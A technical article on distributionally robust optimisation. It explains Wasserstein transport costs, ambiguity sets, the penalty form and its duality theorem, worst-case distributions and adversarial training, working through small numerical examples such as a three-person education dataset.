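# Generating worst-case data with transport-cost penalties on inputs and labels

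## Shifted data, transport cost and the set of nearby distributions

A machine-learning model is trained on one collection of data and then used on another. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the branch of mathematical optimisation that deals with the differences between the two. It looks for the model that performs best under the worst probability distribution in a specified family, rather than fitting a model to a single distribution. The same mathematics can be used to stress-test a trained model. The tester alters the data to increase the model's errors, assigns a cost to each alteration, and records how much the errors grow within a given cost budget. The costs determine which altered data count as plausible.

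### Two ways for data to shift

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a classifier that predicts from demographic census data whether a person is employed. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy is 70% there but 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the classifier already found hard, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data could help. It may have groups that are rare in West Virginia, which would require surveying those groups. Or people with the same demographics may be employed at different rates in the two states, which calls for new labels from Maryland or extra inputs that explain the difference.

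Some notation separates these cases. The covariates $x$ are the inputs a model receives, here the demographics, and the label $y$ is the output it should predict. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on one data point; the simplest version is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The nominal distribution $P_0$ is the starting point for any change, and in practice it is usually a sample of $n$ data points with weight $1/n$ on each. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as

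$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates conditional shift with two newspapers that print the same mix of articles but differ in which articles count as local news because they are in different places.

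The change in average loss splits along the same line. Write $Z_0(x)$ for the model's average loss at input $x$ under the old labels and $Z_1(x)$ for its average loss there under the new ones. Then, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets it out,

$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0],$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new data. The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift and the last term the effect of conditional shift.

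Computing $E_1[Z_0]$ requires the old labels at the new inputs, but the old data may contain no such inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the average is then arbitrary, because a distribution determines $P(y \mid x)$ only where it puts some probability. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing labels only over inputs common to both populations and counting the loss on unfamiliar inputs as covariate shift.

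All of this diagnoses a shift after it has happened, using at least some labelled data from Maryland. Preparing in advance is harder because there is no end to the conceivable shifts. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, describe the target as "adverse but plausible" distributions, which expose a weakness without being arbitrary. Defining "plausible" mathematically requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

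### The cost of moving probability

Let $z = (x, y)$ stand for a whole data point. A transport cost $c(z, z')$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from $z'$ to $z$. It is never negative, and staying put is free. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $M$ over pairs of points whose two marginals are $P$ and $Q$. In the usual picture the distributions are piles of sand, and the coupling is a transport plan that lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

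$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P, Q)} E_M[c(Z, Z')],$$

with $\Pi(P, Q)$ the set of all couplings. Strictly, as the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains, the name belongs to the case where $c$ is the $p$-th power of a metric and one takes the $p$-th root at the end. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, apply it to any cost $c$, which is the more convenient usage.

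Suppose the only covariate is a person's years of further education, and the nominal sample has three people, at 0, 1 and 4 years, with weight 1/3 each. The shifted distribution $Q$ has weight 1/3 at each of 1, 2 and 4. The example ignores labels for now. Because all the weights are equal, at least one plan with the lowest transport cost sends each point's full weight to a single destination, so there are only six plans to check.

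| Destinations of 0, 1 and 4 | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 14/3 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 2 | 20/3 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 8/3 | 22/3 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 8/3 | 26/3 |

With cost $|x - x'|$ the Wasserstein distance is 2/3, and two plans achieve it, either moving two people one year each or moving one person two years. With cost $(x - x')^2$ the distance happens to be 2/3 again, but only the first plan achieves it, because one two-year move now has twice the cost of two one-year moves. The choice of cost therefore affects both the distance and which kinds of change have a low cost.

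A transport plan also repairs the definition of conditional shift. The nominal sample has nobody at 2 years, so there is no old label distribution to compare with the new one there. Chen and Xia compare the new one with the old label distribution at whichever input the plan pairs with 2, and average over all such pairs. In the table, one of the tied plans pairs 2 with 1 and the other pairs it with 0, so the conditional shift would be ambiguous. They add an entropy term to the transport problem, which makes the best plan unique.

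### The ambiguity set and the min-max problem

The ambiguity set of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. DRO chooses the parameters that keep the worst average loss over this set as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} E_P[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

One can read the formula as a game in which a designer picks $\theta$, and then an imaginary opponent, who knows $\theta$, makes the data as bad as possible for it within a transport budget of $\rho$. A stress test keeps $\theta$ fixed and solves only the opponent's problem.

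Take the three people again, with cost $|x - x'|$. Suppose that people keep their labels when they move, and that the classifier is wrong exactly when $x$ is between 2 and 3, inclusive. It makes no mistakes on the nominal sample. The distribution $Q$ above puts one person at 2, so its error rate is 1/3. With the same budget of 2/3, an opponent can raise the error rate to 2/3 by moving the person at 1 to 2 and the person at 4 to 3, since each move uses 1/3. Moving the third person, who has two years to cover, brings the total cost to 4/3 and the error rate to 1. The worst case in a set can therefore be much worse than a typical member at the same distance, because the opponent makes only moves that cause errors.

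Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish DRO from the older field of robust statistics by when the data changes. In robust statistics, outliers or measurement errors contaminate the training data before the decision is made. The statistician can hope to undo the damage, and so searches a set of candidate clean distributions for the most favourable one. In DRO the shift comes after the model is fixed, so it is natural to plan for the least favourable distribution in the set.

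However, optimizing for the worst case over the wrong set of distributions helps little. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that DRO methods, including Wasserstein ones, have been ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. A radius gives useful protection only if, under the chosen transport cost, the shifts that occur in deployment fall within it.

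### Moving points and reweighting them

Wasserstein distance has a main rival in the f-divergences (also written φ-divergences), which compare distributions through likelihood ratios. If $P$ puts weight $p_i$ on the $i$-th of $n$ equally weighted data points, and none anywhere else, then

$$D_f(P, P_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(n p_i),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. Setting $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t - 1)^2$ gives Pearson's χ²-divergence. An opponent with a budget of this kind turns the weights of data points up and down. As Blanchet and colleagues show, the opponent raises the weight of points with above-average loss and lowers the rest, and for a small radius the worst-case loss is roughly

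$$E_{P_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{f''(1)}\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(\ell)}.$$

In the three-person example, every observed loss is 0, so the variance is also 0 and no reweighting produces an error. Reweighting cannot reveal the weak region between 2 and 3 because nobody in the sample is in it.

Whether an f-divergence allows new points depends on how fast $f$ grows. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) splits the general divergence into a part over the observed points and a second part, equal to the probability on new points times the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For KL and Pearson's χ² that limit is infinite, so any probability on a new point puts a distribution outside every ambiguity set. Total variation, with $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}|t - 1|$, has a finite limit and does allow new points, but it is equivalent to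 a transport cost of 1 per unit of probability moved, regardless of distance. $Q$ lies 1/3 from the nominal sample in total variation, and would still do so if its new person had 2,000 years of education instead of 2. Under the cost $|x - x'|$, that change would raise the distance from 2/3 to about 667.

Reweighting is a sensible model when the mix of people changes. If Maryland has more of the people whom the classifier already gets wrong, raising their weight in the West Virginia sample represents that shift. But reweighting cannot represent groups missing from that sample. *3D-Learning* (2026) similarly argues that KL sets limit robustness when test data fall where there were no training data. Transport can reach such places, but it can also move too much probability to rare extremes. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) adds a KL term to the Wasserstein distance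 to limit this. The 2023 framework of Blanchet, Kuhn and their co-authors also combines transport with reweighting, by letting an opponent move and reweight points at once.

### Distributions of images and images as distributions

Work on image classifiers also uses the Wasserstein distance in a second sense, easily confused with the one above. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat a single image as a distribution. They scale the brightness of its pixels to add up to 1 and define the distance between two images as the cost of moving brightness from pixel to pixel. In their six-pixel example, shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure because the brightness moves only a short way, even though individual pixel values change as much as possible. Turning every pixel slightly greyer changes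 each value only a little but requires brightness to move halfway across the image.

Their attack searches a ball of this kind around each image for an adversarial example, an input with a small change that makes a model fail. With a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, it cut a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 94.7% to 3%. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) describes another advantage of the measure, which is that it grows roughly in line with the size of common changes such as translation, unlike Euclidean distance between pixel values. However, *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports tests in which the approximate projection that Wong and colleagues use produced images well inside the ball, so the attack did not use all of the change the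 radius allowed.

In DRO, each point is a whole image, and the mass being moved is probability spread over many images. Wong and colleagues note that their attack perturbs each example, whereas Sinha and colleagues perturb the data distribution. The two ideas could be combined by using the brightness-moving distance as the cost $c$ between two images.

### From robust optimisation to adversarial training

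Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Robust optimisation proper, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single value in a set, began with Allen Soyster in 1973 and revived in the late 1990s after long neglect. Early DRO followed Scarf in fixing a few moments, but very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such sets always include implausible ones. To exclude these, researchers turned to neighbourhoods around a reference distribution. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal first studied optimal-transport neighbourhoods in 2007, for investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. Problems with continuous outcomes required slow global optimisation until Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) showed, in *Data-Driven Distributionally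 Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, that under mild assumptions they reduce to finite convex programs, and in many cases to linear ones. Wasserstein neighbourhoods, which are based on optimal transport, and f-divergence neighbourhoods both remain in use, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives them as its canonical examples.

Deep networks fell outside the convex results. Researchers were meanwhile defending such networks by adversarial training, which perturbs training examples to raise the loss and then trains on the perturbed versions. Each example usually had its own limit on how far it could move. In 2017 Sinha and colleagues recast this as DRO over a Wasserstein ball, which limits only the average transport cost, so one point may move far if others move little. They found the problem intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary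 radius $\rho$, so they replaced the fixed limit with a penalty proportional to the transport cost.

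## Replacing the distance limit with a penalty

With a shared transport budget, how far an opponent should move one data point depends on how far the others move. A penalty removes this dependence. The opponent pays $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost, and so solves

$$\sup_{P} \big\{ E_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, P_0) \big\},$$

where $Z = (X, Y)$ is a data point drawn from $P$ and $\gamma \ge 0$ is the penalty weight.

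### From a radius to a price

We write $V(\rho)$ for the worst average loss within radius $\rho$. In the three-person example with cost $|x - x'|$, the opponent first moves the people at 1 and 4, who are nearest to an error, and then the person at 0, who is twice as far from one. $V$ therefore rises with slope 1 up to $\rho = 2/3$ and with slope 1/2 up to $\rho = 4/3$, then stays at 1.

The same diminishing returns hold in general. If $P_1$ lies within $\rho_1$ of the nominal distribution and $P_2$ within $\rho_2$, an equal mixture of the two has the average of their losses and lies within $(\rho_1 + \rho_2)/2$ of the nominal distribution. $V$ is therefore concave. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) derives the penalty form from the distance limit using little more than this concavity.

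First, sort all distributions by their distance from $P_0$. The penalised problem then becomes a search over distances:

$$\sup_{P} \big\{ E_P[\ell] - \gamma\, W_c(P, P_0) \big\} = \sup_{\rho \ge 0} \big\{ V(\rho) - \gamma\rho \big\}.$$

On a graph of $V$, the right-hand side is the height at $\rho = 0$ of the lowest line with slope $\gamma$ that nowhere falls below the curve. A concave curve is the lower edge of all such lines, so the lines determine the curve:

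$$V(\rho) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \sup_{P} \big\{ E_P[\ell] - \gamma\, W_c(P, P_0) \big\} \Big\}, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

Mathematicians call the step from curve to lines a Legendre transform, and the proof consists of applying it twice.

The upper bound in this result does not require concavity. For any $\gamma \ge 0$ and any $P$ within the radius, $\gamma(\rho - W_c(P, P_0))$ is nonnegative, and adding it to $E_P[\ell]$ gives at most the expression in the outer brackets, so every penalty weight gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The best weight makes this bound exact.

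A solution to the penalised problem is also a worst case within some radius. Suppose $P^*$ solves the penalised problem for some $\gamma$, and call its distance from $P_0$ the achieved radius. Any other distribution within that radius has a penalty no larger than that of $P^*$. If it had a higher loss, it would also have a higher penalised value, which contradicts the choice of $P^*$. So no distribution within the achieved radius has a higher loss than $P^*$. Sinha and colleagues rely on this when they fix $\gamma$ in advance and give up control of $\rho$.

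### One maximisation per data point

The Wasserstein distance is itself an infimum over transport plans, and the minus sign in front of it turns the infimum into a supremum. The opponent therefore chooses a distribution and a plan together. That amounts to choosing a plan $M$ that starts from $P_0$ and may end anywhere:

$$\sup_{M} E_M\big[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, c(Z, Z_0)\big].$$

Such a plan specifies, for each data point $z_0$, how to distribute its weight over possible destinations. No constraint links one data point to another, so the opponent does best by sending the weight of each $z_0$ to whichever destination has the highest loss minus cost. The value there is the robust surrogate,

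$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z} \big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \big\},$$

and the value of the whole penalised problem is its average, $E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)]$. For a sample of $n$ points, $n$ separate searches for a single point replace one search over all distributions. Substituting the surrogate into the formula for $V$ gives the strong duality theorem:

$$\sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} E_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho + E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)] \big\}.$$

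The outer problem on the right has one unknown, $\gamma$, and is convex in it. In the three-person example, someone at distance $d$ from the nearest error has the surrogate $1 - \gamma d$ if that is positive, and otherwise 0, the value of staying put. With $\rho = 1$ the expression to minimise is

$$\gamma + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1 - 2\gamma)_+ + 2(1 - \gamma)_+\big],$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The minimum is 5/6, at $\gamma = 1/2$. This agrees with the direct calculation, in which the first 2/3 of the budget buys an error rate of 2/3 and the remaining 1/3 buys another 1/6.

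The conditions for the theorem have loosened over time. The convex programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cover losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) give much more general versions. The two teams published independently, within days of each other.

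| Source | Transport cost | Loss | Nominal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | A norm | Maximum of finitely many concave functions | A sample |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Lower semicontinuous, and zero only for staying put | Upper semicontinuous | Any with a finite average loss |
| Gao and Kleywegt | A metric to the power $p \ge 1$ | Upper semicontinuous | Any with a finite $p$-th moment and average loss |
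| Zhang and colleagues | Any measurable cost for which staying put is free | Any measurable function | Any that allows the exchange described below |

An upper semicontinuous loss may jump, but it must take the higher value at the jump. The three-person example meets this condition because people at exactly 2 or 3 years count as errors. The exchange in the last row replaces one supremum over plans with an average of separate suprema. Zhang and colleagues prove that the theorem holds for every positive radius if and only if this exchange is valid. The exchange is always valid for a finite sample, so someone stress-testing a model on a dataset can use the theorem with almost any loss and cost.

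The formula can fail at $\rho = 0$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a nominal distribution with all its weight at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. At radius zero no weight can move, so the worst-case loss is 0, but the right-hand side of the theorem is 1 because an arbitrarily short move raises the loss to 1.

### A linear loss

For a linear loss the whole calculation has a closed form. Let the loss be $w \cdot x$ for a fixed vector $w$, leave labels out, and let the cost be squared Euclidean distance. If $u$ is the displacement of a point that starts at $x_0$, then

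$$\phi_\gamma(x_0) = w \cdot x_0 + \sup_{u} \big\{ w \cdot u - \gamma \|u\|^2 \big\}.$$

The gradient of the expression in brackets is $w - 2\gamma u$, which vanishes at $u = w/(2\gamma)$. Every point therefore moves the same distance in the same direction, and the surrogate exceeds the original loss by

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\gamma} - \gamma\,\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\gamma^2} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

The loss itself rises by twice that amount, and the penalty takes back half of the rise.

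By the duality theorem, the worst-case rise in loss for a given radius is the minimum of $\gamma\rho + \|w\|^2/(4\gamma)$ over $\gamma$. The minimum is $\|w\|\sqrt{\rho}$, reached at $\gamma = \|w\|/(2\sqrt{\rho})$. With $\|w\| = 2$ and $\rho = 0.25$, the penalty weight is 2 and each point moves by 0.5. The squared distance is 0.25, which equals the budget, and the loss rises by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The dual objective gives the same total, since $\gamma\rho = 0.5$ and the surrogate gain is 0.5. No plan can raise the loss further because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $w \cdot u$ is at most $\|w\|$ times the root-mean-square displacement.

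A designer who trains against this opponent minimises the ordinary average loss plus $\|w\|\sqrt{\rho}$, a term that grows with the size of the weights. Statisticians have long added such terms to prevent overfitting, a practice called regularisation. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) shows that classical regularised models are special cases of Wasserstein DRO in which changing a label has infinite transport cost. The transport cost on inputs determines the form of the regularisation term, and the radius determines its coefficient.

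### Where the probability goes

Let $\gamma^*$ be the penalty weight that attains the minimum in the duality theorem. Blanchet and Murthy show that a plan within the budget is a worst-case plan if and only if it sends probability only to destinations that attain the surrogate at $\gamma^*$ and, unless $\gamma^*$ is zero, uses the whole budget. A $\gamma^*$ of zero means the budget is large enough to move all the probability to where the loss is highest, as in the three-person example when $\rho > 4/3$.

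If every data point has a single best destination at $\gamma^*$, as with the linear loss, each point moves there with its full weight and the worst-case distribution is unique. In the three-person example with $\rho = 1$, one person's weight has to split. After moving the people at 1 and 4, the opponent has 1/3 of the budget left, which is half the cost of moving the person at 0 to 2, so half of that person's weight moves and the other half stays. Staying at 0 and moving to 2 are equally good at $\gamma^* = 1/2$, because the two-year move gains 1 and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$.

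Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ equally weighted points, then one exists that splits at most one of them and so has at most $n + 1$ locations. Once the candidate destinations are known, choosing how much weight goes to each is a linear program with a single budget constraint, which has a solution that splits at most one point. When the loss counts errors, a greedy solution moves the points nearest to an error first and splits the last one when the budget runs out. A point moves if its transport cost to the nearest error is below $1/\gamma^*$ and stays if it is above. Apart from ties, the worst-case error rate is therefore the share of the nominal data within transport cost $1/\gamma^*$ of an error.

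A dataset cannot contain a fraction of a record, but a tester can copy every record $K$ times and move each copy whole. Gao and Kleywegt show that the result then falls short of the true worst case by at most a constant divided by $nK$, provided $\gamma^*$ is above the rate at which loss grows relative to cost far from the data. Two copies are enough in the example. Splitting a record is unnecessary when the loss is concave in the data point and the cost is convex, because replacing two destinations with their weighted average does not lower the loss or raise the cost.

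Classical robust optimisation also shares a budget across the training points, but it moves each point whole, while the Wasserstein version can split points. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two agree for linear models if the data meet a dispersion condition (in regression) or a separability condition (in classification). Without the relevant condition, the classical problem has no efficient algorithm but the Wasserstein problem can still be solved efficiently, so allowing points to split can make the worst case easier to compute.

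With a fixed $\gamma$, there is no need to split a person's mass between tied destinations, because they have the same penalised value and any one of them will do. However, whole moves at a fixed $\gamma$ cannot achieve some radii. In the three-person example, they can never achieve a radius of exactly 1, because at $\gamma = 1/2$ the person at 0 either stays, for a total transport cost of 2/3, or moves, for a total of 4/3.

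### When no worst case exists

Sometimes the supremum is finite but no distribution attains it. Gao and Kleywegt consider nonnegative data, a nominal distribution with all its weight at 0, cost $|x - x'|$ and loss $\max(0, x - a)$ with $a > 0$. Take $a = 1$ and a budget of $\rho = 0.5$. Moving all the weight to 0.5 uses the whole budget but causes no loss, so the opponent does better by moving a small fraction of the weight further.

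| Fraction moved | Destination | Transport cost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.499 |

The loss approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, as a vanishing amount of probability moves off to infinity. The duality theorem still gives the correct value of 0.5, with $\gamma^* = 1$. But at that penalty weight, the only point that attains the surrogate's value is 0 itself, so a tester who ran the penalised problem would see no movement.

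The escape happens because, far from the data, loss and cost grow at the same rate. Gao and Kleywegt show that a worst case exists whenever $\gamma^*$ is strictly above the limiting ratio of loss to cost far from the data. With squared distance as the cost, that ratio is zero here. The worst-case plan then moves 12.5% of the weight to the point 2, which gives an average loss of 0.125. Restricting the data to a closed and bounded range, such as valid pixel values, also prevents escape.

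If the loss grows faster than the cost, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, exclude costs that are a distance raised to a power below 2 because squared error grows faster than these costs. An infinite value in such a case results from a poor match between cost and loss, so we can learn little about the model from it.

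Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can construct a worst-case distribution for losses that their convex programs cover or, where none exists, a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst-case value. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give similar programs for regression and classification with a fixed model and suggest using the resulting distributions in stress tests.

### An average budget or a limit for each point

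With a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each data point, the opponent in standard adversarial training maximises

$$E_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{z:\, d(z, Z_0) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z)\Big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between data points. This too is a worst case over a Wasserstein ball, but for a different Wasserstein distance. If the cost is $d^p$, the longest moves dominate the average as $p$ grows. After taking the $p$-th root, only the longest one counts in the limit:

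$$W_\infty(P, P_0) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P, P_0)} \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{M}\, d(Z, Z_0).$$

The essential supremum is the largest distance that any weight moves, ignoring moves of zero probability. If $W_\infty(P, P_0) \le \varepsilon$, some plan keeps all the weight of each data point within $\varepsilon$ of where it started. Moving one point does not affect how far the others can move, so the opponent maximises the loss separately within the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each point. This gives the adversarial-training objective. Zhang and colleagues prove the equality for continuous distances on any complete and separable space, including Euclidean space.

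Both the per-point limit and the penalty therefore lead to one maximisation per data point, but they distribute movement differently. In the three-person example, with a per-point limit of 0.9 years, nobody can move far enough to cause an error, so the worst-case error rate is 0. With an average budget of 0.9 years, the people at 1 and 4 move one year each, 35% of the third person's weight moves two years, and the error rate is 78%. At the same radius, the average budget never gives a lower worst case than the per-point limit, because any plan that moves no point more than 0.9 years also moves points by at most 0.9 years on average.

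The linear loss hides this difference. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the opponent has no reason to favour any point, and a per-point limit of 0.5 gives the same rise of 1 as an average squared distance of 0.25. Squared error is more revealing because its slope increases with the size of the error. For linear regression with coefficients $\beta$ and prediction errors $r_i$, Stefansson and colleagues prove that, when only inputs can move and the cost is a norm to the power $p \ge 2$, the worst-case loss is

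$$\sup_{t_i \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(|r_i| + t_i \|\beta\|_*\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i^{\,p} \le \rho,$$

where $t_i$ is the distance that point $i$ moves and $\|\beta\|_*$ is the most that a move of unit length can change a prediction. This is adversarial training with a separate limit for each point, except that the opponent chooses the limits subject to a shared total.

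Suppose two data points have errors of 1 and 3, and $\|\beta\|_* = 1$. The average squared error is 5. A per-point limit of 1 raises the errors to 2 and 4, and the average squared error to 10. From there, the squared error grows at a rate of 2 per unit of squared distance for the first point and 4 for the second, so an opponent with a shared budget shifts some of it to the second. With $p = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, the best moves are about 0.45 and 1.34, and the average squared error is 10.47. Both rates are then about 3.24, which is $\gamma^*$. Because the same penalty weight applies to every point, points where the loss rises more steeply move farther.

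The appropriate budget depends on the shift under study. A per-point limit suits an attacker who alters each image and must keep every change too small to see. An average budget suits a change of population in which most people stay the same and a few become very different, but a plain average of distances does not distinguish many short moves from a few extreme ones. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, criticise the average budget for admitting distributions far more dispersed than the data, but they also point out that $W_\infty$ excludes every distribution with unbounded support. They propose intermediate distances that replace the average with other summaries of the transport cost, such as its average over the moves where it is highest.

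The budgets also differ in how hard it is to find the worst case. Within a per-point limit, the loss of a deep network usually has many local maxima, and Sinha and colleagues note that adversarial training may miss the highest one. A penalty can remove the extra local maxima if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough for the cost to outweigh the curvature of the loss.

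## Choosing the cost of changing an input

A penalised stress test makes the changes that raise the loss most relative to their transport cost, so the cost on inputs largely determines what the altered data look like. A change with a low cost counts as small even if a person would notice it immediately. In this section, labels stay fixed and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing the input $x'$ to $x$.

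### Norms, weights and masks

Two possible changes to a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1 are brightening every pixel by 0.1 and turning a single black pixel white.

| Size of the change | Every pixel by 0.1 | One pixel by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes, $\|u\|_1$ | 78.4 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm, $\|u\|_2$ | 2.8 | 1 |
| Maximum norm, $\|u\|_\infty$ | 0.1 | 1 |

The overall brightening is ten times smaller than the single white pixel when measured by the maximum norm, but almost three times larger when measured by the Euclidean norm. Sinha and colleagues point out that a large maximum-norm budget can make an image unrecognisable, whereas a budget on the sum of absolute changes allows a concentrated change to a critical region. They train with the Euclidean norm because they think it reasonable in most settings to assume that an opponent changes influential features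 more than others.

To see how the opponent divides up a change, suppose a row of a table records three covariates for a person (education, age and household size), each measured in standard deviations. The loss is linear with slopes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty weight is 1, and each cost is a squared norm.

| Norm in the cost | Change in education, age, household size | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
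| Euclidean | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Maximum | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.605 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.180 |
| Euclidean, education changes counted double | 0.075, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.110 |
| Euclidean, education frozen | 0, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.065 |

The patterns of movement are more informative than the rises for comparing the norms, because the maximum norm of a change is never larger than its Euclidean norm, so the same $\gamma$ penalises it less. Under the Euclidean norm, features move in proportion to their slopes. Under the maximum norm, they all move equally far, and under the sum of absolute changes, only the feature with the steepest slope moves.

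The fourth row uses a weighted cost,

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i a_i^2 (x_i - x_i')^2,$$

with $a_i = 2$ for education and 1 for the other features. Some weighting is unavoidable in tabular data, because recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars raises the squared cost of the same change a million times. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. But a feature that differs widely between people may hardly differ between populations, so equal weights after this step are still an assumption about which shifts are likely.

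Weights also alter the regularisation that robust training applies to a linear model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) pairs each norm on the data with the dual norm that measures the model's coefficients, and a weight that multiplies in one divides in the other. For a linear loss with slopes $w_i$, the term $\|w\|\sqrt{\rho}$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\rho \sum_i w_i^2 / a_i^2},$$

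so training shrinks the coefficient of a heavily weighted feature less.

An infinite weight freezes a feature. Any plan that changes the feature for a positive share of the data has infinite average cost, so it is excluded at every radius. Every distribution that remains in the ambiguity set therefore has the same distribution of frozen features as the nominal one. Sinha and colleagues suggest using infinite weights to confine changes to a small region of an image. In practice, the tester leaves the frozen coordinates out of the search. Infinite costs also appear in recent statistical work. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a method for transferring knowledge between datasets, allows them, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that none of its costs is a metric.

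Freezing one column while others change can create impossible records. If age is frozen and education is not, the worst-case data may include a 17-year-old with ten years of further education. The tester therefore has to either use a mask that freezes columns that depend on one another together, or restrict the search to valid combinations.

### Squared and unsquared costs

Whether to square the norm matters as much as which norm to use. Suppose that the loss is convex in $x$, that $x$ can be any vector, and that moving $x$ by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$, where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which this holds. With an unsquared norm as the cost, the robust surrogate is

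$$\sup_x \big\{ \ell(x) - \gamma \|x - x_0\| \big\} = \begin{cases} \ell(x_0) & \text{if } \gamma \ge L, \\ \infty & \text{if } \gamma < L. \end{cases}$$

If $\gamma \ge L$, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so leaving the input unchanged is optimal. If $\gamma < L$, there are two points between which the loss rises faster than $\gamma$ per unit of distance. Because the loss is convex, it keeps rising at least that fast along the line past the second point, so the opponent can gain without limit by moving further.

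Logistic regression illustrates the difference. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$ with labels $y = \pm 1$, and we take $\|w\| = 2$, so $L = 2$. The table shows how far a point on the decision boundary moves.

| $\gamma$ | Cost $\|x - x_0\|$ | Cost $\|x - x_0\|^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | No limit | 1.96 |

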